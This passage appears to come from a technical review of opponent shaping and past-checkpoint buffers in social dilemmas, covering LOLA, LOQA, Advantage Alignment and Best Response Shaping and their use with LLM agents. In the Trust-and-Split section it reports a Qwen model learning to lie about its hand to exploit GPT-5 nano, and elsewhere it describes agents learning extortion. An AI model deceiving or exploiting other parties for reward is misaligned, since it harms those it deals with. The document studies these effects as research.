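Geritz (2011) calculated how much time two tit-for-tat players lose in this way. If each makes the wrong move with probability ε and mistakes are rare, they spend about 2γε/(1 − γ) of their time outside mutual cooperation. With γ = 0.9, the full formula gives 14 per cent for ε = 0.01 and 51 per cent for ε = 0.1. The same error rate reduces cooperation more in longer games, because retaliation after a mistake can continue for more rounds.

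In an infinitely long game, any error rate above zero reduces tit-for-tat's average payoff against itself to 2.25, the mean of the four payoffs. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, showed that such mistakes reverse the evolutionary result that favoured tit-for-tat. When mistakes are rare, constant cooperators earn nearly 3 against tit-for-tat players, so they take over by selection rather than by chance. Defectors then exploit them. With rare mutation, large populations of the same three strategies now end up almost entirely defecting.

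Adding Pavlov changes the outcome again. Pavlov corrects mistakes. If it defects by accident against a constant cooperator, it also keeps defecting and gets a higher payoff, so constant cooperators can't spread in a Pavlov population. In a game where cooperation costs c and gives b, Pavlov wins against the other three strategies if b/c is above 2. Without tit-for-tat, b/c has to be above 3, even when selection is weak.

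Imhof and colleagues calculated the long-run shares for a population of 10,000. With b/c = 1.5, constant defectors made up 97 per cent and Pavlov less than 1 per cent. With b/c = 2.5, Pavlov made up 97 per cent. Tit-for-tat never exceeded 2 per cent in either case, but it made the shift from defection to Pavlov possible because it can invade a population of defectors and Pavlov can't. Nowak and Sigmund had already reported Pavlov's unexpected success in simulations with mutation and selection in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993).

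Noise, such as exploration, also weakens the reason to cooperate with a reciprocal partner. A tit-for-tat player who makes the wrong move with probability ε cooperates with probability 1 − ε after cooperation and ε after defection, so its r falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε. By Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, a stronger dilemma lowers the error rate at which cooperating with this player stops being worthwhile, from 25 per cent when c/b is 0.5 to 10 per cent when c/b is 0.8.

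When training against a buffer, the learner has to try moves it doesn't currently favour, or it won't discover that a tit-for-tat checkpoint rewards cooperation. Random moves by the checkpoint only make that reward harder to detect. With ε-greedy agents, a program can switch off exploration for the stored opponents only. This is harder with an entropy bonus, because the bonus has already shaped the checkpoint's move probabilities.

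## Past-agent buffers in the Coin Game and Commons Harvest

Training against its past versions can teach a naive learner to cooperate only if some of those versions reciprocated, and plain self-play rarely produces such versions. Opponent shaping can produce them, because it gives an agent a reason to reward cooperation and punish defection. Researchers have combined opponent shaping with a buffer of past agents in the Coin Game and Commons Harvest, two social dilemmas harder to play than the IPD. The few tests that remove the buffer suggest that shaping produces most of the cooperation and the buffer makes the results somewhat steadier.

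### How LOLA creates a reason to reciprocate

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with a method they named LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent assumes that the other player is about to take one naive learning step, and raises its reward after that step:

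V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because the agent's behaviour determines what the other player would gain from each change. With some simplification, the agent's update is the naive gradient plus the term

η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first derivative measures how much the agent gains when the other player's parameters change. The second measures how a change in the agent's own parameters would redirect the other player's learning.

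The model of reciprocity from the previous section shows why this helps. With cost c, benefit b and an agent whose reciprocity is r, each extra cooperation brings the other player b·r − c. Against a constant defector, a naive agent has no reason to raise r. But if the agent became slightly more willing to answer cooperation, the other player's incentive to cooperate would rise by b times as much, and each extra cooperation would be worth b − c·r to the agent. The LOLA term for r is therefore

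η · b · (b − c·r).

This is positive for every r because b > c. With b = 2, c = 1 and r = 0, it is 4η. LOLA thus provides a gradient towards reciprocity, which plain self-play among defectors lacks.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in the IPD with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. Both players always used their latest policies, so this cooperation emerged with ρ = 0. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both scored higher than naive learners did against each other, and the LOLA agent gained more.

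LOLA needs the other player's parameters, or an estimate of them, and it models that player as naive. When two LOLA agents play each other, this assumption is false for both. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt to the other's influence. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces a variant, POLA, whose updates do not depend on how a network represents its policy. POLA was the main competitor to the methods that used buffers.

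### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Simulating how another network would learn takes a lot of computing time. In LOQA, Aghajohari and colleagues replaced this simulation with the simpler assumption that the other player prefers moves that earn it more. They modeled the probability of move b as proportional to e^(Q₂(b)), where Q₂(b) is the other player's expected total reward after b.

The agent can influence Q₂ through its own responses. Suppose two agents start by moving at random. If one begins to defect more often after the other defects, the other's value of defecting falls. If it cooperates more often after the other cooperates, the other's value of cooperating rises. An agent that includes this effect in its gradient moves towards tit-for-tat.

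Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues, reduces the same idea to a change in one number. In policy-gradient learning, the advantage of a move is the reward that follows it minus the reward the agent expected in that situation. Moves with a positive advantage become more likely. Write A₁ for the agent's advantage and A₂ for the other player's. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ in round t with

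A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · H(t) · A₂(t),

where H(t) = γ·A₁(t − 1) + γ²·A₁(t − 2) + … adds up the agent's past advantages, with recent rounds counting most. The weight β sets the strength of the shaping (and has nothing to do with the β of an entropy bonus). H is positive if the agent has recently done better than it expected, and negative if it has done worse. The signs of H and A₂ give four cases, which Duque and colleagues call cooperative, empathetic, vengeful and spiteful:

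- Cooperative: the agent has been doing well and the move helps the other player. The shaping term makes the move more likely.
- Empathetic: the agent has been doing well, but the move hurts the other player. The move becomes less likely.
- Vengeful: the agent has been doing badly and the move would help the other player. The move becomes less likely.
- Spiteful: the agent has been doing badly and the move hurts the other player. The move becomes more likely.

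If the other player cooperates in a round with the IPD payoffs used so far, the agent cooperates half the time, and later rounds are ignored, then cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1.5 for the other player. Defecting has the opposite values. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, H is 1.71 if the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds, and −1.71 if it was −1 in each. In both cases, the shaping term has a size of 0.9 × 1.71 × 1.5 ≈ 2.31.

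| Move | A* after two good rounds | A* after two bad rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 + 2.31 = 1.31 | −1 − 2.31 = −3.31 |
| Defect | 1 − 2.31 = −1.31 | 1 + 2.31 = 3.31 |

Without the shaping term, the agent would learn to defect in both columns. With it, the agent learns to cooperate after good rounds and defect after bad ones if β is above 0.43. H records how well the agent did but not who was responsible, so bad luck can also make the agent less cooperative.

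Duque and colleagues proved that the extra terms in LOLA and LOQA also consist of products of the two players' advantages, though the proof for LOLA requires a strong assumption about the policy's gradients. They also proved that Advantage Alignment leaves Nash equilibria unchanged, because all advantages are zero there, so the extra term vanishes. In social dilemmas, constant mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the method cannot lead agents out of it once they have fully settled there. It has to steer them away earlier, while they still try both moves.

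*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how it does so. Early in training, the estimates of expected reward lag behind the improving policy, so rewards keep exceeding them and H is positive on average. The shaping term then adds some of the other player's advantage to the agent's own, much as if the two shared their rewards. The effect fades as the estimates catch up.

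This argument requires rewards to rise during training. If both players drift towards defection and their rewards fall, the lagging estimates will be too high and the bias should reverse. A buffer of early opponents, which are still easy to earn points from, might delay that fall, but nobody has tested this. The 2026 experiments simulated companies and investors dealing with climate risk, and the listed settings include no buffer of past agents. Advantage Alignment still produced more total wealth than PPO. Training against current copies made Advantage Alignment's runs more stable but hurt PPO.

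### The Coin Game

In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid, usually 3×3, where red and blue coins appear one at a time. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents cooperate by picking up only coins of their own colour.

If both agents take every coin they can reach, one of them loses 2 points on half of all coins, so their combined score averages zero. If each takes only its own colour, every coin adds a point. Duque and colleagues give the loss as 3 points, in which case two greedy agents together lose half a point per coin on average.

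The incentives resemble those of the IPD, but the agents must first learn to reach coins, and both defection and retaliation take several steps. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. When the LOLA agents had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 per cent.

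### LOQA with and without its buffer

For LOQA's Coin Game run, Aghajohari and colleagues kept every saved version of the agent in a buffer and drew every opponent uniformly from it, so ρ was 1. By the end of the 6,000 updates, the average opponent was about 3,000 updates old. Over the whole run, about 47 per cent of the training games were against versions from the first 1,000 updates.

Training this heavily against old opponents would be a poor choice for a naive learner, which would mostly learn to exploit them. The LOQA agents nevertheless learned to cooperate. They averaged 0.3 points per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that takes every coin, they averaged −0.05, about the same as POLA's −0.03. LOQA needed two hours of training, while POLA needed eight.

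Aghajohari and colleagues also trained LOQA without the buffer. They found that the buffer was "not essential", but that agents trained with it cooperated more with each other and lost less to constant defectors. They tested only ρ = 1 and ρ = 0. Agents still cooperated without the buffer, so the shaping term must be the main source of cooperation in this game.

The buffer could plausibly improve results in two ways. Aghajohari and colleagues say that it changes slowly, which makes training less variable. Old versions that grab coins indiscriminately may also keep the agent practised at retaliating, which would explain the better results against defectors. To separate the two effects, one could fill the buffer only with cooperative past versions, which should keep most of the stability but remove the practice against greedy opponents.

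In LOQA's IPD run, retaliation faded without a buffer. The run's settings list random moves with ε = 0.2, so accidental defections should have been common. If ε stayed at that level, the agents became less willing to punish defections even though they encountered them regularly. This fits the earlier calculation that punishing a reciprocal partner's mistake yields a lower return than letting it pass. The Coin Game experiment differed in its networks and kind of exploration as well as its buffer, so its result doesn't show that a buffer would have helped in the IPD.

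Exploration is harder on a larger grid because an agent moving at random is less likely to discover retaliation. Aghajohari and colleagues trained three seeds of each method on grids up to seven squares wide. They set a strict standard that required agents both to cooperate with copies of themselves and to resist an opponent that always defects. All LOQA runs met this standard on grids up to six squares wide, and all but one did on the largest. POLA and M-FOS, a method that treats each whole game as one move in a larger game, never met it on grids wider than three squares. The experiment compared complete methods, so it doesn't show whether the buffer helped LOQA on the larger grids.

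### A buffer that trains the opponent

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, used past agents for a different purpose. A single learning step is a poor model of an opponent that can train for a long time, and they found that such an opponent could exploit POLA agents. They therefore trained a second network, the "detective", to approximate the best response to any agent it faces.

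Each round of training has three parts:

1. The detective plays an agent from the buffer and learns to earn more against it. To judge how that agent behaves, it simulates short continuations of the game, in which the agent faces random moves.
2. The current agent plays the detective. Its gradient includes the effect of its own policy on the detective's choices, so it learns to behave in ways that make cooperation the detective's best reply.
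3. The current agent plays a copy of itself, with an update that works as if the two shared their rewards.

The buffer holds only the newest 512 agents, and the program adds a little random noise to their parameters to make them more varied. The agent never plays against them, so its own ρ is 0. The old versions are used only to train the detective to respond to many kinds of behaviour.

In the Coin Game, the trained agents earned 0.33 per step against each other, close to the 0.34 earned by two agents that always cooperate, while POLA agents earned 0.23. To test whether an opponent would do better by cooperating with the trained agents, Aghajohari and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations before each move. The search always cooperated with the trained agents but found ways to gain by defecting against POLA. When the two kinds of agent played each other,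 POLA answered cooperation with defection 950 times, and the trained agents retaliated after 84 per cent of these. The trained agents did the same to POLA 72 times, and POLA retaliated after 31 per cent.

Against an opponent that always defects, however, the agents averaged −0.11 and POLA averaged −0.03, so POLA punished constant defection more effectively. An agent that never retaliates gets −0.31 against the same opponent.

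When Aghajohari and colleagues removed both the buffer and the noise, scores stayed close to the full method's but varied more between runs. This agrees with LOQA's result, although it comes from only three seeds. Because they removed both parts at once, we can't tell which one mattered. Even without a buffer, the detective met a changing series of agents as the current one learned. Aghajohari and colleagues warn that more complex games may need more variety than either version provides.

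### Extortion

Leaving out self-play had a much larger effect than leaving out the buffer. In a six-round IPD, where a complete search of the game replaced the detective, agents trained without self-play learned to defect in the first round and then copy the other player. Aghajohari and colleagues call this "cynic-tit-for-tat". In a long game, cooperating is still the best reply to it, but two copies of it defect against each other in every round. With exact gradients instead of sampled ones, the agents learned extortion.

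William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies for the IPD in 2012. An extortioner chooses its probabilities of cooperating so that, over a long game, its gain over mutual defection is always a fixed multiple of the other player's gain:

extortioner's average − P = χ · (other player's average − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is larger than 1. With the payoffs used so far, one strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

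| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds on average. It earns 3.73 per round and the other player earns 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. If the other player always defects, both end up earning 1 per round. A player that maximises only its own reward therefore does best to cooperate every time, although the extortioner still defects in some rounds. Two extortioners end up in mutual defection.

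We would expect an agent to learn this if its only training partner always gives the best reply. The partner accepts any deal better than mutual defection, so the agent learns to offer as little as possible. Self-play removes this incentive because a copy of the agent won't accept such a deal. In the Coin Game, agents trained without self-play likewise scored well against the tree search but did not cooperate with each other, and they exploited opponents that always cooperated.

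Agents can therefore learn to exploit an opponent that adapts to them, even if that opponent trained on a varied buffer. In this experiment, games against a current copy made the agents cooperate with each other, which is a reason to keep some such games in any mixture. This reason is not decisive, because the copies also shared their rewards, and ordinary self-play without shared rewards would not have the same effect.

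### Advantage Alignment with a buffer

Duque and colleagues used LOQA's buffer in their Coin Game experiments, with the same capacity and saving interval, but set the current agent's share to zero. Their agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators, and constant defectors did not exploit them. Their scores were similar to LOQA's. Because both methods trained on the same kind of opponent mixture, the comparison provides some evidence about the two shaping terms but not about the effect of the mixture.

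In the IPD they also used only past versions. Ten seeds learned policies resembling tit-for-tat, using a network that could remember all 16 rounds.

The derivation of opponent shaping assumes that the other player learns and will adjust to the agent's behaviour, but with ρ = 1 the agent trains against stored checkpoints, which never adjust. In these experiments the agent therefore learns to reward and punish opponents that cannot respond by learning. This can still work, because the shaping term uses only the advantages observed in each game and does not require the opponent to change. The benefit appears later, when the agent meets a partner that does respond.

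A varied buffer may also suit the formula particularly well. If an agent plays only its current self and both always cooperate, the rewards are as expected, so H is close to zero and the shaping term has little effect. Past versions that defect produce bad rounds, where the vengeful and spiteful cases apply. A run without the buffer could test this, but Duque and colleagues do not report one.

### Commons Harvest

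Commons Harvest Open extends the problem to seven players. They share an area with six groups of apple bushes and get 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and not at all when none are. Each player gains by eating quickly, but if everyone does, the bushes die out and nobody can eat. Each player sees only an image of the area around it and can "zap" other players to drive them off.

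With more than two players, Advantage Alignment replaces A₂ with the sum of all the other players' advantages. H still records only the agent's own results, so the agent treats the other six players as a group. If one of them empties a bush, the formula makes the agent less likely to help any of the six.

Duque and colleagues filled five of the seven places with copies of the current agent and the other two with past versions from a buffer, to make the agent robust to different kinds of players. Only the five current copies supplied data for learning. Every game therefore contained past versions, but for each learning agent they made up two of the six other players, or a third. The opponent mixtures in this group of experiments compare as follows:

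| Method and game | Buffer | The agent trains with | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, IPD and Coin Game | None | Another current agent | 0 |
| LOQA, IPD | None | Its current self | 0 |
| LOQA, Coin Game | Up to 10,000 agents, one added every 10 updates | Past versions | 1 |
| Best Response Shaping, Coin Game | Newest 512 agents, used to train the detective | The detective and its current self | 0 |
| Advantage Alignment, IPD | Up to 10,000 agents, one added every update | Past versions | 1 |
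| Advantage Alignment, Coin Game | Up to 10,000 agents, one added every 10 updates | Past versions | 1 |
| Advantage Alignment, Commons Harvest | Past versions | Four other current copies and two past versions | One third of the other players |

None of these papers reports runs with different values of ρ in the same setting. For Best Response Shaping, Aghajohari and colleagues searched over buffer sizes from 10 to 16,384 but don't report results for each size. The change from ρ = 1 in the Coin Game to ρ = 1/3 in Commons Harvest doesn't isolate the effect of ρ either, because the game, the network and the number of players also changed.

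The split of five and two also matches the evaluation, in which five copies of the trained agent shared the area with two greedy agents they had not met before. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong baseline agent scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two test scenarios, and no other method averaged more than 0.94. Each score comes from the best of ten seeds, so a typical run may do worse.

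Duque and colleagues also varied the shaping weight β. With β = 0.5, agents in most runs learned to eat apples as fast as possible. With β = 1, the agents guarded individual bushes, drove others away and ate with moderate restraint, and this policy scored best in the evaluation. With β = 2, agents in most runs learned to move between bushes and leave some apples on each. These agents earned the most as a group, but greedy newcomers exploited them.

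Duque and colleagues mention no change to the opponent mixture in these runs. If it stayed the same, including two past versions in every game did not prevent agents from becoming greedy when shaping was weak, or from being exploited when it was strong. The exploitation may have persisted because the buffer held only the agents' own past versions. Those that had already learned restraint would give the current agent little practice against persistently greedy opponents, and the greediest early versions may have played too poorly to provide it. Piche and colleagues later applied Advantage Alignment to language models, keeping the shaping term and the buffer but having the agent play its current self in half of the games.

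## A checkpoint buffer for language models in three social dilemmas

A small network starts training with random behaviour, so the first checkpoints in its buffer are poor players. A language model has already learned to follow instructions and was trained on a great deal of text about fairness and bargaining. Piche and colleagues asked whether this earlier training keeps language models from learning to defect and, if not, whether Advantage Alignment with a buffer helps. They first published the study in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. The *Juan Duque* page on the website of Mila, the Montreal institute where the work was done, lists it as accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in November 2026.

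### The three games

The first game is the IPD with the same payoffs as before. The prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in language models' training data, so Piche and colleagues left its name out of the prompt and called the two moves A and B. The prompt contains the payoffs and an instruction to maximise total points over all rounds. In each round, the model outputs one letter and then receives the other player's choice.

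In each round of Split No-Comm, two players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. The players always value at least one kind of item differently, but their values add up to the same total. Each player states how many of each item it wants. If the two requests for an item add up to more than 10, the program divides the 10 in proportion to the requests.

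Suppose hats are worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, books are worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and balls are worth 1 to both. If they cooperate, Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books, they share the balls, and each earns 105. If both ask for everything, they split each item equally and earn 60 each. If Bob asks for everything while Alice cooperates, he earns 111.7 and she earns 53.3.

Trust-and-Split has only one item, 10 coins, but the players no longer know each other's values. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand. Each player sends one message and then submits a request. To cooperate, a player has to tell the truth about its hand, ask for all the coins if it has the better hand, and ask for none if it has the worse one. The hands and requests are revealed before the next round, so a player can find out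 if the other lied.

The table gives the average points per round when each player either always cooperates or always asks for everything. The Split No-Comm figures average over all possible values. The Trust-and-Split figures assume that a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, as in Split No-Comm.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy against a cooperator | Cooperator against a greedy player |
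|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

All three games are prisoner's dilemmas, but the temptation to defect is much weaker in the two bargaining games, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split. In Split No-Comm, cooperating costs a player about 14 points and gives the other player 59. By Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, cooperation then pays if the partner is at least 24 percentage points more likely to cooperate in response to cooperation than to defection. In Trust-and-Split, the threshold is 10 percentage points. In the IPD, it rises from 25 percentage points near mutual defection to 67 near mutual cooperation. A modest amount of reciprocity should therefore be enough to sustain cooperation in the bargaining games, if the agents can learn it.

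### Naive learners become greedy

Piche and colleagues first trained several open models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, as naive learners. In self-play, all of them ended up near the greedy payoffs in all three games.

In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before they became greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and became greedy without first improving on greedy play. By the end, agents in Split No-Comm requested the maximum even for items they valued less. Agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands, and then both asked for all the coins.

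The head start therefore didn't protect the models, but it changed what the buffer would contain. A naive agent's early checkpoints in the IPD are partly cooperative, which helps only if they also punish defection, because an agent earns more by defecting against a partner that cooperates regardless.

A frozen model from outside the training run was exploitable. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano in Trust-and-Split. After about 150 training steps, the smaller Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano, and its lead kept growing. It sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock and asked for most of the coins, and GPT-5 nano accepted. They did only one run because GPT-5 nano's replies were expensive, but in the revised study, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was exploitable in the same way. In the game they printed, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning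 dealt with arithmetic and didn't address whether the other player might be lying.

### Checkpoints as small adapters

A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter needs about 14 gigabytes, so a buffer of 100 complete copies would need 1.4 terabytes.

Piche and colleagues instead trained LoRA adapters with about 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to some of them:

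W + (α/r) · BA.

Here r is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be, and α scales its size. The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. The study uses r = 32 and α = 64, so the correction is 2·BA. An adapter takes up about 14 megabytes, or 0.1 per cent of the model's size, so a thousand checkpoints need roughly as much space as one full copy of the model.

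The program changes opponents by switching adapters while keeping the large model in place. When B starts at zero, as it usually does, the first adapter changes nothing, and the oldest possible opponent is the original chat model. All later opponents are that same model with different adapters, so they may share tendencies and weaknesses that sampling more opponents from the buffer would not remove.

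The list of settings gives ρ = 0.5 but not the buffer's capacity, the saving interval or the rule for choosing among the stored adapters. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to get these from the released code.

### Advantages from groups of games

Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of each player's advantage in every round. The earlier experiments with small networks used a second network trained to predict the expected reward. Training such a network has often been unstable or ineffective for language models, so Piche and colleagues estimated the advantage by comparing games.

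They start several games with the same random numbers, which gives the players the same item values or hands in each game. If K games share these conditions, the advantage of a player in round t of game k is

A(t, k) = G(t, k) − average of G(t, m) over the other K − 1 games,

where G is the player's discounted reward from round t to the end. Suppose K is 4 and a player collects 20 points from round 3 onwards in one game, and 14, 16 and 18 in the others. Its advantage in round 3 of the first game is 20 − 16 = 4.

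The comparison removes differences due only to lucky hands. It also needs no extra play, whereas the usual method for language models would sample several continuations from every stage of every conversation. The revised study uses the name "multi-agent GRPO" for naive learning with this baseline, after GRPO, a common method for training language models on single prompts.

The method is less exact in later rounds because the games have diverged by then. If the players have stopped cooperating in one game but still cooperate in the others, both will have negative advantages in the first game whatever they do next. In ordinary policy-gradient learning, this mostly adds noise. The shaping term is more sensitive because it multiplies the other player's advantage by the agent's past advantages, and the product of two negative numbers is positive.

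Piche and colleagues found a related problem when they tried shaping weights β of 0.5, 1 and 2. If β was too large, agents could increase the shaping term by doing badly themselves. If it was too small, they learned much as naive agents do. The researchers therefore chose the smallest weight that reliably led away from greedy play, which was 0.5 in the IPD, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

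### What the full method learned

Most agents trained with the shaping term and the buffer learned to cooperate with each other and to resist greedy opponents. In the IPD, they learned tit-for-tat. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with agents trained to maximise both players' points and almost always defected against greedy ones.

The study's two versions describe the agent's strategy in Split No-Comm differently. According to the first, it was closer to grim trigger, and a single greedy request could lead to lasting retaliation. In the revision's example game, the agent retaliates, then cooperates again when its partner does. The difference matters because a grim-trigger agent can't recover from a mistake.

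The first version also reports that the agents in Split No-Comm reached about 86 per cent of the full cooperative score. Two greedy players already reach 65 per cent (82.5 out of 127.5), so the agents gained only about 60 per cent of what cooperation could add.

Most training runs succeeded, but of the eight per game, two in Split No-Comm and two in Trust-and-Split stayed at the greedy score, and one in the IPD was unstable. Piche and colleagues attribute the poor runs to a mismatch between the program that generates the games and the one that calculates the updates. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In the poor runs this mismatch eventually grew, the updates got worse, and the model stopped following the required answer format. Answers then had to be requested again more often, which left time for fewer updates.

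Piche and colleagues ran the most informative test of the theory of buffers without using a buffer. They froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a naive learner against it. The learner could not exploit the frozen agent and learned to cooperate with it.

A frozen agent is a checkpoint. So even a purely selfish language model can learn to cooperate by training against a late checkpoint from a successful run, at least if it plays nobody else. It was not yet clear whether a naive learner's own past checkpoints would include any that were as useful.

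### Removing one part at a time

Piche and colleagues tested this by removing the buffer in one set of runs and the shaping term in another. The table shows average points per round over three seeds. The percentages are shares of the possible gain over greedy play, based on the payoffs calculated above.

| Training method | IPD | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping and buffer (ρ = 0.5) | 2.96 (98%) | 111.38 (64%) | 41.34 (62%) |
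| Shaping, no buffer (ρ = 0) | 2.84 (92%) | 82.72 (0%) | 42.12 (65%) |
| Buffer, no shaping (β = 0) | 1.00 (0%) | 83.45 (2%) | 29.04 (7%) |

The bottom row shows the clearest result. A naive learner that played half of its games against its own past versions became greedy in all three games, even though the earliest of those versions was a chat model willing to cooperate. Together with the frozen-agent test, this supports the view that a buffer can preserve reciprocity but can't create it, for language models as well as for the small policies in the calculations.

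Removing the buffer made little difference in the IPD or Trust-and-Split. The methods of Aghajohari and colleagues also worked without a buffer in the Coin Game. In Split No-Comm, removing the buffer lowered the average by almost 29 points, to within a quarter of a point of greedy play. The shaping term and the buffer were enough only when used together in this game.

This is the largest effect of a buffer in any of the social dilemma experiments, but it rests on very few runs. An average of 82.72 suggests that all three runs without the buffer became greedy, since even one run at 100 would have pulled the average up to about 88 if the others scored 82.5. Of the eight runs with the buffer, two became greedy. If the buffer had no effect, the chance that the five greedy runs out of eleven would include all three without it is

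C(5, 3)/C(11, 3) = 10/165 ≈ 0.06.

This is a one-sided Fisher test, and it probably overstates the evidence. If each of the three games had a 6 per cent chance of producing a gap like this by luck, at least one would do so about 17 per cent of the time. The comparison with eight runs also includes runs from outside the three-seed test. With only three runs on each side, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, which requires every run on one side to succeed and every run on the other to fail.

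The technical fault in the poor runs is another reason for caution. If the same mismatch between programs caused the runs without a buffer to fail, the result may be weak evidence about strategy. A buffer could conceivably make this fault less common by slowing the drift of the agent's text, but that benefit would not come from practice against old opponents.

The choice of the shaping weight β may also have favoured the full method. Piche and colleagues picked the smallest value that worked. If they did this with the buffer switched on, β was only just large enough for the full method, and the runs without the buffer might have worked in Split No-Comm with a β of 2.

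The small differences in the other games don't show that the buffer is useless there. In Trust-and-Split, one greedy run out of three would lower the average by up to 7.5 points, almost ten times the gap between the two methods. The IPD gap of 0.12 could come from one run being 0.36 points worse than the others.

Average scores also don't show whether the buffer served its main purpose. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators score the same against their own copies, so the agents trained without a buffer, which averaged 2.84 in the IPD, could be either. Telling them apart would require testing the agents from both sets of runs against greedy opponents and against their own old checkpoints.

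### Exploration or stability

Piche and colleagues changed their reasons for using the buffer when they revised their paper. In the first version, they wrote that "exploration suffers" when opponents lack diversity. In the revision, they say the buffer encourages robustness and maintains diversity and stability, and refer to AlphaStar's results on forgetting.

The revised wording is easier to defend because the study did not measure exploration. Measuring it would require, for example, comparing how many different requests the agents make in Split No-Comm, or how often they try cooperating after a greedy round, with and without the buffer. A higher final score doesn't show that the agents explored more, since they might try the same range of moves either way but get more useful responses from a mixed set of opponents.

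Little in the settings would have encouraged exploration directly. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. Only the IPD had an entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.01, and the program divided the points by 5. For a single choice where defecting earns 1 point more, this bonus would keep the probability of cooperating at about two in a billion. The bargaining games had only a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

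The buffer might also help through the group baseline, even if the agent tries no new moves. If the program draws opponents separately for each game, as the description implies, the games in a group have different opponents. Suppose the agent asks for everything in a group of four games with the item values in the example above. Three opponents do the same, but the fourth is an old checkpoint that cooperates. The agent earns 60, 60, 60 and 111.7 points in that round. Ignoring later rounds, its advantage is about +52 in the fourth game and −17 in each of the others.

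The shaping term then makes the agent more likely to help the fourth opponent in the next round and less likely to help the other three, even though it behaved the same way in every game. The agent learns to treat opponents according to how they have treated it. If all four opponents were greedy copies of the current agent, the four scores would be equal and every advantage would be zero, so neither the ordinary gradient nor the shaping term would change the agent.

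I find this a plausible explanation for why Split No-Comm needed both parts. It also fits why the buffer alone failed, because without the shaping term the differences between opponents are only noise. But it doesn't by itself explain why shaping was enough in Trust-and-Split. Perhaps the messages there produced enough variation between games even without old opponents. One could check by measuring how much advantages vary within a group in each game, and by giving all the games in a group the same stored opponent.

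### Transfer to another model

The full method did not work on Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which limits what we can conclude from the successful runs. All stored opponents in a run descend from one starting model, so changing that model changes both the learner and the opponents in its buffer. If Olmo 3 starts with less reciprocity, or has more trouble with the answer format, its buffer might preserve nothing useful. We can't tell from this failure whether the buffer, the shaping term or the training software was at fault.

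We can't assume that ρ = 0.5 works for language models in general. Piche and colleagues compared it only with using no buffer, so even for the models that learned to cooperate, 0.1 or 0.9 might have worked as well or better.

### Other ways to vary a language model's opponents

No published study seems to have varied ρ for a language model. Several have changed the opponents in other ways, mostly in competitive games.

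*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did measure a kind of diversity. It trained Qwen models by self-play on three conversational games with a winner and a loser, including a trading game called Negotiation. During ordinary self-play, the 4-billion-parameter model's training reward and game length, the usual signs of progress, both rose, but the model won less and less often against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model from Google.

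They tracked the variety of results with a number they call match entropy:

H = −(1/log 3) · [p(win) log p(win) + p(draw) log p(draw) + p(loss) log p(loss)].

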